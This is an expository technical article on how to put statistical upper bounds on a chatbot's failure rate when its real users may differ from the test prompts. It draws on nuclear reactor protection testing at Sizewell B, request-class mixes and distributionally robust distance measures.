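# Bounding a model's failure rate when its users are unknown

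## Failure rates, test samples and the unknown user population

The failure rate of a computer system is the share of its inputs on which it gives an unacceptable output. Engineers usually estimate it by running the system on a sample of thousands of inputs, counting the failures, and using the count to calculate an upper bound that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. Operators of nuclear power stations use this method to check the computers that shut down reactors. Developers of language models do much the same when they count a model's bad replies to a set of test prompts. In both cases, the bound applies to real use only if the test inputs resemble the inputs the system receives in use.

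A reactor's designers know fairly well which events its computer will have to handle, but the developer of a public chatbot does not know who will use it or what they will type. This is why there is interest in upper bounds on the failure rate that hold for a range of possible user populations at once. Reliability engineering, robust statistics and recent work on language model evaluation are all relevant to this problem.

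Suppose a chatbot answers 3,000 test prompts without a failure. A standard calculation then gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1% on prompts like those in the test. Whether that limit also holds for the chatbot's users depends on where the developer got the test prompts and who the users turn out to be.

### What a failure rate depends on

Let x be a prompt, the text a user sends. The per-prompt failure probability, q(x), is the chance that the system fails when it receives x. For ordinary software, q(x) is either 0 or 1. As Littlewood explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), a program that has failed on an input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault, and the uncertainty is about when such an input will next occur. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal nine times in ten and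 dangerous instructions one time in ten, making q(x) 0.1.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this quantity for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and called it "elicitation probability". One way to estimate it is to sample many replies to a single prompt and take the share that shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts had small but non-zero values, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that had looked ineffective when the model replied only once.

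The test distribution, P, is the distribution from which the developer drew the test prompts. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of prompts that real users send. The failure rate under Q is the average of q(x), where each prompt counts in proportion to how often users send it:

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · q(x), summing over all prompts x.

R(P) is the same average, weighted by the test distribution. The formula depends on the model only through q, and q alone does not determine the result, so a failure rate depends on both the model and the population. Littlewood made this point about operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. In 2000 he thought it was not yet possible to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability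 of failure per demand*, showed how to do this when the two environments differ only in how often each type of input occurs.

The two averages can be far apart. Suppose the chatbot always fails on one group of prompts and never fails on any others. If that group makes up one in 10,000 of the prompts in P but one in 20 of the prompts that a particular set of users sends, then R(P) is 0.01% and R(Q) is 5% for the same model. The developer would probably not notice the problem, because a test of 3,000 prompts drawn from P has about a 74% chance of including none from the group.

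### The limit when users match the test

In the simplest case, Q equals P. For each test, the evaluator draws a prompt from P, the chatbot replies once, and a judge labels the reply as acceptable or as a failure. If the labels are right, each test fails with probability R(P), no matter how q(x) varies from prompt to prompt. If the tests are also independent (a condition with its own difficulties), the chance that all N pass is (1 − R(P))^N.

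Now consider different values that the true rate might have. At a rate of 0.5%, a clean run of 3,000 tests would be a freak event, with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. At 0.05% it would happen 22% of the time, which is unremarkable. The upper confidence limit, b, is the rate at which the probability of a clean run has dropped to a small value α that the tester chose beforehand:

(1 − b)^N = α, so b = 1 − α^(1/N), which is close to ln(1/α)/N.

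For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is just under 3. With N = 3,000, the limit is 0.0998% by the exact formula and 0.0999% by the approximation, which always errs on the cautious side. Statisticians call the shortcut b ≈ 3/N the rule of three. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, works the same example in reverse, advising anyone who wants a 95% limit of 0.001 to run 3,000 trials "and hope for the best".

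The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate is above b, a clean run has a probability below 5%, so over the long run a tester who follows the rule will issue a false limit in at most one test campaign in twenty. People often read the result as a 95% probability that this particular system's rate lies below b. That reading needs a prior, an assumption about how likely the various failure rates were before the test. In the zero-failure case, the choice of reading hardly changes the arithmetic. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, the procedure-based calculation requires 4,603 clean tests, while a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 4,602.

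Real tests usually find some failures, and the Clopper-Pearson limit (1934) applies to any number of them. With k failures in N tests, the limit b is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α. There is no simple formula for b for general k, but Scholz shows that it equals the (1 − α) quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which a spreadsheet can compute in one cell. In his check example, 12 failures in 1,600 trials give an observed rate of 0.75% and a 95% limit of 1.21%. For a test of 3,000 prompts, the limits are as follows.

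| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.67% |

A single failure raises the 95% limit by more than half. To bring the limit back to 0.1%, the developer would need about 4,700 tests in total if one failed, or about 7,750 if three failed.

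The limit is also standard in machine learning. *COIN* (2025) applies it to the failure rate of foundation models in selective question answering, where a model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it as a "reliability certificate" for control policies learned by trial and error, counting failed episodes in a noisy simulator.

A developer who patches the model after a failure may not add later tests to the count from before the patch. Littlewood's reason is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the earlier test record puts no limit on how bad that fault is. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests it has passed since the repair. Retraining a language model to stop one bad reply may alter its replies to any other prompt, so it is hard to see a case for a less strict rule.

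Even a valid limit of 0.1% allows many failures at the scale on which chatbots operate. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts and the traffic of deployed models at billions of prompts a day. At a billion prompts a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly a million failures daily. Reducing b tenfold requires ten times as many clean tests.

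### Sizewell B

The best documented use of the zero-failure limit on safety-critical software comes from Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system is a computer that monitors temperature, pressure, neutron flux and other readings, and shuts the reactor down when they leave the safe range. Each event that requires a shutdown is called a "demand", and the relevant figure is the probability of failure on demand, which is R(Q) with demands in place of prompts. A 1991 government answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* describes plans for a computer-based primary system and a secondary system without a computer. The nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software being operated until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

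*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original requirement was a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the simpler secondary system. The regulators accepted that figure on qualitative grounds, chiefly the quality of the production process and an extensive analysis of the code. The statistical tests were done only after the reactor was licensed.

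Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that the final version of the system faced 5,000 simulated demands in those tests, to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The formula gives ln(100)/5,000, or 0.092%, just below the 0.1% target. Meeting the original target of 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 46,000 demands without a failure.

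The calculation depends on conditions that Bishop and Povyakalo quote from IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety. Demands in the test must follow the same distribution as demands in operation. The runs must be independent, and some mechanism must detect every failure. There must be more than 100 tests and no failures. A reactor protection system meets most of these conditions easily. It normally resets after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state. Failures are easy to recognise because the right response to nearly every simulated accident is to shut the reactor down.

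Matching distributions takes more work. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, the paper that later authors cite for the Sizewell tests, insist that realistic inputs are not enough. Even if the plant could really produce every simulated accident, the estimate will be wrong if the test contains too many or too few of one kind. The engineers therefore had to list the events that could trigger a demand, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, and estimate how often each would occur. Much chatbot testing requires only that the inputs be realistic. A benchmark may consist entirely of plausible prompts without showing how often people send them.

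British nuclear operators still use the method. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes recent cases at the energy company EDF, including a chain of two devices that raises an alarm when the strain on a component changes too fast. The engineers ran about 3,000 tests on one device and more than 3,000 on the other. In early runs, no alarm sounded for certain changes just beyond the threshold, because one device rounded a time setting to the nearest five seconds, which its documentation did not mention. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a fresh set of tests, which produced no failures.

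Kuball's cases also show that the operational distribution depends partly on judgement even here. In one, experts supplied the shapes of the strain changes. In another, the test plan for a set of motor protection relays gave each of four functions a weight of exactly one quarter in every operating mode, which looks more like a convention than a measurement.

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at ONR, the British nuclear regulator, "highly" recommends statistical testing and expects confidence levels of 95% to 99%. But it says the main case for the software should rest on other methods, such as evidence of how its makers built and checked it. It considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure rate that can be justifiably claimed for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques.

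### Why the range of populations needs a boundary

A chatbot developer who cannot estimate Q might instead seek a limit on the failure rate that holds for every possible population. R(Q) is an average of the values q(x), so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when a population sends only the worst prompt. The worst-case failure rate over all distributions is therefore the largest q(x), which does not depend on Q.

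*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) covers how to make decisions when the relevant probability distribution is itself uncertain. Its term "ambiguity set" corresponds here to the family of deployment distributions for which a limit on the failure rate should hold. Kuhn and colleagues state as a general result that if this family contains every distribution on the possible inputs, the problem reduces to guarding against the single worst input. They note that this older, purely worst-case approach can be too conservative for practical use, which is part of the reason researchers began to study smaller families.

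A limit on the largest q(x) is conservative, and for a chatbot no feasible test can establish a useful one. Suppose one chatbot never fails, and a second is identical except that it always fails on one prompt, to which P gives a probability of one in a billion. A test of 3,000 prompts has about 3 chances in a million of including that prompt. If the test doesn't include it, neither chatbot fails, although the worst-case failure rate is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A tester who inferred any limit below 1 from a test with no failures would be wrong about the second chatbot in more than 99.999% of tests, whereas 95% confidence allows errors in only 5%. The tester can therefore claim only a limit of 1, which holds for every system without testing.

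A thousand times as many tests would raise the chance of finding the bad prompt to 0.3%. Exhaustive testing would remove the uncertainty, but Bishop and colleagues regard it as a very rare exception even for conventional software. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, and each string would need many trials because a chatbot's replies vary.

One could instead make an assumption about the model rather than the population. If similar prompts always had similar failure probabilities, we could use the result for one prompt to estimate the failure probability of similar ones. But that assumption would need to be justified for language models, and a jailbreak is often just a change of wording that turns a refusal into compliance. Populations that concentrate on one bad prompt could also occur in practice. If a working jailbreak appeared on a popular forum, many people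 might paste in the same text on the same afternoon.

Jones and colleagues forecast the largest per-prompt failure probabilities, but their method does not remove the obstacle. It takes the ten highest values in a small evaluation set and extrapolates to the highest value expected among many more prompts. When the researchers forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, the largest value among 90,000 draws from a distribution is a different quantity from the largest value among all prompts, and the method explicitly assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers address the change in scale and set aside the change in population.

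A useful limit therefore requires restricting the family of possible user populations. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% if the family contains only P and 100% if it contains every population. Some families between these extremes might be defensible for a real product. One consists of all populations that send the same types of request as the test, in unknown proportions. Another consists of all populations in which no prompt is more than, say, ten times as common as in the test. Kuhn and colleagues describe many families that are neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, with a radius that the analyst can widen or shrink until only the reference is left.

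For a chatbot, the radius has to be chosen using information from outside the test, such as records of what people have typed into similar products. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) makes the general point that forming and interpreting a worst-case bound both require some background knowledge of how strong the shift may be.

### The form of the guarantee

The claim worth having about a chatbot with unknown users is then this:

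With probability at least 95% over the random draw of the test sample from P, R(Q) ≤ b for every Q in the family.

It means that the worst-case failure rate over the family is at most b. Because "for every Q" is inside the probability statement, a company can look at the test results before deciding in which country to launch, and the limit still holds if the users there fall within the family. But the company must fix the family before the test, rather than look at the results and then pick the family that gives the most flattering number.

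Such a claim can be wrong for two reasons. First, the sample may by chance contain too few of the prompts on which the model fails. The 95% confidence level accounts for this, and more tests help. Second, users may send prompts in different proportions from the test distribution, and only a wide enough family of user distributions protects against that. If the developer runs 300,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000, the limit for users who match the test distribution falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, but the limit for an unrestricted family stays at 100%.

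The two are easy to confuse because both appear in one sentence that contains percentages. Scholz warns of a similar confusion in the simplest case, where one confidence statement contains two probabilities. The limit b concerns future operation "under the same set of conditions", and the confidence level concerns the data used to calculate b. *CORE-RL* adds a third number, the highest failure rate one is willing to accept, which is a decision about risk and cannot be derived from statistics. None of these numbers is the probability that the users belong to the family.

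Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the real users fall within the family. The chance that they do and that the sample was not misleading could then be as low as 75%, so quoting "95% confidence" for the deployed chatbot would overstate what anyone knows. Bishop and colleagues treat doubts about whether a test's assumptions are true as part of the uncertainty. They find these doubts generally harder to quantify than the effect of a limited number of tests, and likely to need expert judgement. They report that in the Sizewell case there was no clear answer to how confident the assessor had been in the accepted figure of 1 in 1,000, or how confident the regulator had needed to be.

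## Bounds when the mix of request types is unknown

In the simplest useful family of user populations, only the mix of request classes is unknown. The developer sorts prompts into classes, such as coding questions, medical questions and requests for stories, and assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as the test contained, but in unknown proportions.

The mix matters because a language model's failure rate can vary widely between types of request. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks. It failed on 9% of yes/no questions about short passages, 45% of multiple-choice reading questions, and 53% and 58% of the problems in two sets of programming tasks. Their method averages such rates, weighting each by how common that type of task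 is in real use. They had no usage data, so they based the weights on the number of questions in each benchmark, and they warn that such substitutes do not suit a real deployment.

### One region for every mix

Let q_i be the failure rate in class i, the average of q(x) over the prompts in that class, and let p_i be the share of users' prompts that fall into it. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

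R(Q) = Σ p_i · q_i, summing over the classes.

Suppose the developer ran n_i tests in class i, N in total, and all of them passed. If q_i is the failure rate in class i, the chance of such a clean run is the product of (1 − q_i)^(n_i) over all classes. Bishop and Povyakalo's joint confidence region contains every combination of class failure rates for which this chance is at least α. With α = 0.05, any combination outside the region would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

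The limit for a particular mix is the highest value that Σ p_i · q_i takes anywhere in the region. A computer can search for it, but enlarging the region slightly gives a formula. Since 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), every combination in the region satisfies

Σ n_i · q_i ≤ ln(1/α).

The product n_i · q_i is the average number of failures in n_i tests at failure rate q_i. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 3.0, so a run with no failures rules out any combination of rates that would produce more than three failures on average.

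Those three could all belong to one class, and the limit has to allow for the class where they would do the most harm. Raising the average count in class i by one means raising q_i by 1/n_i, which adds p_i/n_i to the overall failure rate. The worst class is therefore the one with the largest p_i/n_i, and

R(Q) ≤ max(p_i/n_i) · ln(1/α).

No class can fail more than 100% of the time, so when the worst class has fewer than three tests (five at 99% confidence), the formula's limit is valid but higher than necessary. If a class has no tests, the developer must assume that it always fails and add its whole share to the limit.

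The region depends only on the test counts and α, not on the shares p_i. The limits for all mixes are correct together if the true class failure rates lie inside the region, and the clean run had a probability below 5% if they lie outside it. A developer can therefore calculate limits for a hundred mixes from one clean test and still have 95% confidence that all of them are correct.

### A test with five classes

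Let t_i = n_i/N be the share of the tests that went to class i. The limit for a matching mix is ln(1/α)/N, as in the simplest case, and for any other mix it is S times as large, where

S = max(p_i/t_i).

This scale factor, S, is the largest ratio of deployment share to test share across the classes. It is a simple case of a density ratio, which also exists for populations without classes. S is 1 when the mixes match and above 1 otherwise, and it does not depend on the confidence level. Bishop and Povyakalo also interpret it as a reduction in the effective number of tests, because N tests drawn from the test mix provide as much evidence as N/S tests drawn from the deployment mix.

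The numerical example has 3,000 tests with no failures, divided among five classes of request, with only six tests in the rarest class. If users send the same mix of requests as the test, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The example then increases one class's share of requests by 10 percentage points at the expense of others, and compares the original test with two larger ones.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Limit if this class gains 10 points | The same, with 300 extra tests in class 3 | The same, with 300 extra tests in every class |
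|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The 4.0% comes from class 3, whose share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%. The model could fail on 39% of class 3 requests and still have a 5% chance of passing all six class 3 tests, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. The formula gives 5.1% instead because its approximation is poor for so few tests. The scale factor is 51, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 59 tests drawn from this mix.

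Adding 300 tests to class 3 removes that weakness. The worst case is then a rise in class 1, which gives a limit of 0.23%. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.22%, apparently a misprint, since their text gives an increase by a factor of 2.3.) With 300 extra tests in every class, the limit stays at 0.1% as long as no class gains more than 10 points.

That last design takes 4,500 tests. If the developer had run all 4,500 in the original proportions, the limit for a matching mix would have been 0.067%, so the protection makes the limit somewhat looser for the expected users. Getting the protection by enlarging the test in its original proportions would take 153,000 tests to give class 3 the 306 it needs.

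An older formula by Ehrenberger, which Bishop and Povyakalo criticise, is unsafe for mixes like this one. It sums p_i²/n_i over the classes and multiplies by ln(1/α), which gives a limit of 0.6% when class 3's share rises by 10 percentage points. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.2%, apparently leaving out the logarithm.) If class 3 failed 10% of the time, the overall failure rate would be at least 1.0%. All six class 3 tests would still pass with a probability of 53%, so a tester using the formula would issue a false limit about half the time.

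Rare classes are the main problem, because a small error in estimating a small share can make the true share many times the assumed one. If a developer believes that one prompt in a million belongs to some class and the truth is one in 10,000, the limit can rise a hundredfold. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest giving every class a minimum number of tests. Running at least five tests for each of fifty very rare classes would add no more than 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a 0.1% limit at 99% confidence. But five tests in 4,600 are enough only while the class makes up no more than about 0.1% of prompts, so this would do little for a chatbot if a rare type of request suddenly became popular.

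### Ceilings on the class shares

If the developer knows nothing about the mix, all users might send prompts from the same class. The worst-case failure rate over the family is then that of the worst class, and the limit is ln(1/α) divided by the smallest n_i. In the original five-class test, class 3 had the fewest tests, with six, so the limit would be 39% by exact calculation. A limit of 0.1% for every possible mix requires about 3,000 clean tests in each class, or 15,000 in all.

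Each class still needs only 3,000 tests, even though there are five classes. If the 0.1% limit is false, at least one class has a failure rate above 0.1%, and that class would pass all 3,000 of its tests less than 5% of the time. In their later work on systems built from separately tested components, Bishop and Povyakalo found a similar rule, in which the limit depends on the set of components with the fewest total tests, among the sets whose joint failure would bring down the system.

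Developers often know more than nothing. They may be sure, for instance, that medical questions will never exceed 30% of their traffic. If c_i is the highest share that class i could have and b is the limit the developer wants, the number of clean tests needed in that class is

n_i = (c_i/b) · ln(1/α).

Bishop and Povyakalo state this rule with one ceiling for all classes, but the reasoning also works with a separate ceiling for each. For b = 0.1% at 95% confidence, the total number of tests is 3,000 times the sum of the ceilings. If the developer knows the mix exactly, the ceilings equal the shares and add up to 1. If the developer knows nothing about the mix, each ceiling is 1 and the sum is the number of classes. In the five-class example, ceilings 10 percentage points above the test shares add up to 1.5, which gives the 4,500 tests. Twenty classes that each stay below 15% would need 450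 tests apiece, or 9,000 in all, compared with 60,000 without ceilings.

To set a ceiling or check one later, somebody must be able to tell a prompt's class from the prompt alone. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a chain of language model agents that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, and sorts the chemicals by whether they have one statement or several. That is part of the answer the agents are supposed to find, so nobody could sort a log of real requests by it. The researchers note that sorting a log would require a stand-in such as molecular size.

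They also estimated a range for the failure rate when three models vote on the answer. Letting the mix vary, with single-statement chemicals making up anywhere from 5% to 35% instead of a fixed 20%, increased the width of that range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the width came from the small amount of test data, which covered only nine chemicals.

Another option is to monitor the mix after release and add tests as needed. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) propose this for self-driving cars in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*. The manufacturer collects data from all its cars on the road, updates its estimate of how often each class of driving situation occurs, and runs more tests when the estimated risk exceeds a set level. For a class with t tests and no failures, they estimate the failure probability as 1/(2 + t), which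 is a posterior mean and has no confidence level. For the mix in which class 3 gains 10 percentage points, this formula gives an overall failure rate of 1.4%, about a third of the 95% limit.

A developer could run the same loop with the confidence limit. If class 3 grew to 10.2% of the traffic, 300 more passed tests in that class, with no failures, would bring the limit back to 0.1%. Adding tests repeatedly does not weaken the confidence level while the model stays the same and no test fails, because a false limit would still require a run of passes with a probability below 5%. However, the developer needs access to the traffic, and the 0.1% limit does not hold from the time the mix changes until the extra tests are complete.

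### When some tests fail

If a chatbot developer accepts a small failure rate instead of repairing the model and starting again after each failure, they have to use tests that contain failures. This requires a new definition of the joint region.

Fewer failures are always better evidence than more when there is a single class, but the order is unclear when there are several. For example, one failure in the six tests of class 3 may be better or worse evidence than two in the 1,500 tests of class 5, depending on the mix. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which Buehler introduced in 1957. The tester ranks all possible results before the test. The region then contains the combinations of rates that would produce the observed result or a better one with a probability above α. For one region to be valid for every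 mix, the ranking must not depend on the mix.

The simplest ranking counts failures and ignores the class in which they occurred. The number 3.0 in the formulas then becomes 4.7 after one failure and 7.8 after three. This ranking is crude because failures in one class weaken the limits for the others. Ten failures in class 5, for example, would raise the number to 17, and the six clean tests of class 3 would then support no limit below 100% for that class.

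Election auditors have a method that keeps the classes separate. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to combine ballot samples from Colorado counties with different voting systems. Counting errors that make an election result wrong can be split between the counties in many ways, and the audit may stop only when the samples are strong enough evidence against every such split.

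For request classes, the method takes a combination of class failure rates and calculates a P-value for each class, which is the chance of seeing no more failures than the test found. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of these P-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per class. The region contains every combination that passes this comparison. For five classes, the 3.0 becomes 9.15 even when no test has failed.

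The developer can also calculate a separate Clopper-Pearson limit for each class. With five classes, each limit needs 99% confidence for all five to hold at once with 95% confidence. The developer can then average the limits, weighting them by any mix of classes. If the original 3,000 tests produce no failures, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Limit for a matching mix | Limit if class 3 gains 10 points |
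|---|---|---|
| Ranking by total failures | 0.10% | 4.0% |
| Fisher's method | 0.30% | 8.0% |
| Separate limits at 99% | 0.72% | 6.0% |

Li makes a similar comparison for a system that works only if both of its components work. One component passed all six of its tests, and the other passed all eight. At 90% confidence, bounding each component separately gives a lower bound of 42% on the system's reliability, while a joint calculation gives 68%.

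The developer must choose a method before the test. A developer who uses 3.0 after a run with no failures, but switches to Fisher's method after a failure, can be wrong in two ways, each with a probability of up to 5%, so can claim only 90% confidence.

### Different prompts within a class

Every limit above multiplies each class's failure rate in the test by that class's share of users' prompts. This is correct only if users' prompts within each class follow the same distribution as the test prompts in that class.

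Suppose that every class passed 3,000 tests, and that medical questions make up 20% of prompts both in the test and in use. In the test, one medical question in 1,000 is about a child's dose of a medicine, and the model fails on half of these. The class therefore has a failure rate of 0.05%, which is within the 0.1% limit, and passing all 3,000 tests is not surprising. Then a website for parents adopts the chatbot, and children's doses become 10% of medical questions, while the mix of classes stays the same and the scale factor is still 1. The class now fails 5% of the time, which is fifty times the limit, and contributes one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

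The results of Tunctürk and colleagues show a real case of such a concentration. The weakest of their three models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in 30 of 70 runs on chemicals with several hazard statements. The runs covered seven chemicals, ten times each, and the model failed every time on three of them and never on the other four. The measured rate of 43% is therefore the share of chemicals it failed on. Users asking about this class of chemicals could see any failure rate from 0% to 100%, depending on which ones they chose.

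The guarantee can include an allowance for this. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, do so for a related problem, predicting whether a language model's verdicts as a judge are correct when the mix of tasks has changed. Their guarantee subtracts a penalty for changes within groups, equal to the fraction of all traffic that would have to move to restore the assumed proportions. In the medical example that fraction is about 2%, so a corrected limit would be 2.1%, enough to cover the extra point. But the developer would have to know about the change to calculate the penalty. Shihab and Afrin point out that unlabelled data from the new population cannot put an upper limit on it without further assumptions.

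Labelled data can expose some violations of the assumption. Shihab and Afrin compared the average labels within groups before and after each shift. They rejected the assumption in none of the 336 cases where they had built the shift by changing only the mix, and in 71 of the 336 where the shift was a move from one real task to another. A rejection could also mean that the relation between inputs and correct labels had changed, and failing to reject the assumption does not confirm it.

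The developer can also split the classes more finely. If children's doses had been a separate class with a ceiling of 2% of all prompts, the rule for ceilings would have required 60 tests there, and those tests would almost certainly have caught a model that fails on half of such questions. This adds little testing, but the developer has to think of the split before the test.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, recommends splitting inputs into classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples from a class. Changes in the mix of samples within a class would then not affect its failure rate. He concedes that this is hardly achievable with realistic resources and recommends making the classes as fine as is practical. For a chatbot's refusals, classes with uniform failure rates would have to separate a request the model refuses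 from a rewording it answers, so the developer would need to know which rewordings work before designing the test.

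## Bounds over all populations close to the tested one

Request classes protect a developer only against changes in the mix of classes that were defined before the test. Another kind of family needs no classes and contains every deployment distribution, Q, within a chosen distance of the test distribution, P.

The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimization, where the usual aim is to train a model that performs well under the worst distribution in such a family. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied this training problem for a broad class of distances. A tester only has to find the worst distribution for a finished chatbot, which is easier.

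### Four distances and their worst cases

Suppose the chatbot either always fails on a given prompt or never does. Let e be the total probability of the failing prompts under P, and f their total probability under Q. Then R(P) = e and R(Q) = f.

A population can raise f only by sending failing prompts more often. The population closest to P that reaches a given higher f makes all the failing prompts more common by one factor and all the other prompts rarer by another. Uneven changes within either group can increase the distance from P without raising f. The worst case therefore depends only on e and the radius, not on which prompts fail.

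A density-ratio limit of G means that no prompt is more than G times as common in deployment as in the test, or Q(x) ≤ G · P(x). Adding this up over the failing prompts gives f ≤ G · e. Since no failure rate can exceed 100%,

worst-case failure rate = min(1, G · e).

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of prompts. The failing prompts are such a set. If the distance is at most d, f can exceed e by at most d, so

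worst-case failure rate = e + d, up to 100%.

Chi-squared divergence adds up (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x) over all prompts. With only two groups to consider, the sum is (f − e)²/e + (f − e)²/(1 − e), which simplifies to (f − e)²/(e(1 − e)). Setting this equal to the radius r and solving for f gives

worst-case failure rate = e + √(r · e(1 − e)), up to 100%.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence adds up Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)). For two groups and a radius of h, the worst case is the value of f above e at which

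f · ln(f/e) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/(1 − e)) = h.

This equation has no closed-form solution for f, but its left side increases as f rises above e, so a computer can find f by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

Kuhn and colleagues prove general theorems from which the total variation and chi-squared formulas follow. Published radii can't always be compared directly, because papers define these distances differently. Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of one half in front of chi-squared, so their radius of 0.5 is a radius of 1 here. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses a total variation distance twice as large as the one above, so its radius of 0.2 is a radius of 0.1 here.

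All four formulas still give valid limits when failure on each prompt is random, though the limits are then often higher than necessary.

### From a test result to a limit

The developer doesn't know e, only an upper confidence limit on it, b. Each worst-case formula increases with e until it reaches 100%, so if e is at most b, putting b into the formula gives a number at least as high as the true worst case. This bound also has 95% confidence, because it can be wrong only if e is greater than b.

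Failed tests are also easier to handle than with classes, because the tester needs only the total number of failures and doesn't have to rank the possible results in advance. With one failure in 3,000 tests, b is 0.16%, and a density-ratio limit of 10 raises the bound to 1.6%.

The table uses starting limits of 0.1%, which requires 3,000 clean tests, and 0.01%, which requires 30,000. The last column gives the number of clean tests needed to bring the worst case down to 0.1%.

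| Distance | Radius | Worst case from 0.1% | Worst case from 0.01% | Clean tests for a worst case of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 30,000 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 10.1% | 10.0% | No number is enough |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3 million |
| KL | 0.1 | 3.75% | 2.3% | More than 10^47 |

Under a total variation limit, the worst-case failure rate is the tested rate plus the radius, so a tested rate much smaller than the radius barely affects it. A density-ratio limit only multiplies the tested rate, so ten times as many tests without a failure always lower the worst case tenfold. A chi-squared limit falls between the two, since its worst case shrinks roughly with the square root of the tested rate.

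The KL bound looks moderate at first, but further testing barely lowers it. Raising the share of failing prompts from e to f requires a divergence of roughly f · ln(f/e). Because the logarithm grows so slowly, even extremely rare failing prompts can become fairly common within a radius of 0.1.

The four radii in the table are not equivalent, so part of the contrast comes from the choice of numbers. A fairer comparison sets the other three radii just large enough to include every population with a density ratio of at most 10. The most extreme of these populations sends only prompts from one tenth of the test distribution. It lies at a total variation distance of 0.9, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of ln(10), or about 2.3. If the failure rate on the test distribution is 0.1%, the worst-case rates at these radii are 90.1%, 9.6% and 43%, compared with 1% under the density-ratio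 limit. For rare failures, a density-ratio limit can therefore allow very large changes in what users ask about and still give a usable bound.

It also includes the calculation for request classes as a special case. If users' prompts within each class follow the same distribution as the test prompts, the largest density ratio is the scale factor S, and G · b is the same limit as before. A change within a class just raises the ratio.

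Total variation distance alone gives a looser limit on the failure rate than classes do. When one class gains 10 percentage points at the expense of others, the total variation distance is 0.1. In the five-class example, 4,500 tests without a failure were enough for a limit of 0.1% across all such changes. Without classes, the limit for a distance of 0.1 stays above 10% however many tests the developer runs, because the extra tenth of the traffic might all be failing prompts.

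### Protection for every large enough group

A density-ratio limit is easier to explain to people outside statistics as a minimum size for the population, as a share of the test distribution. Duchi and Namkoong note that a limit of G covers exactly those populations that make up at least 1/G of that distribution.

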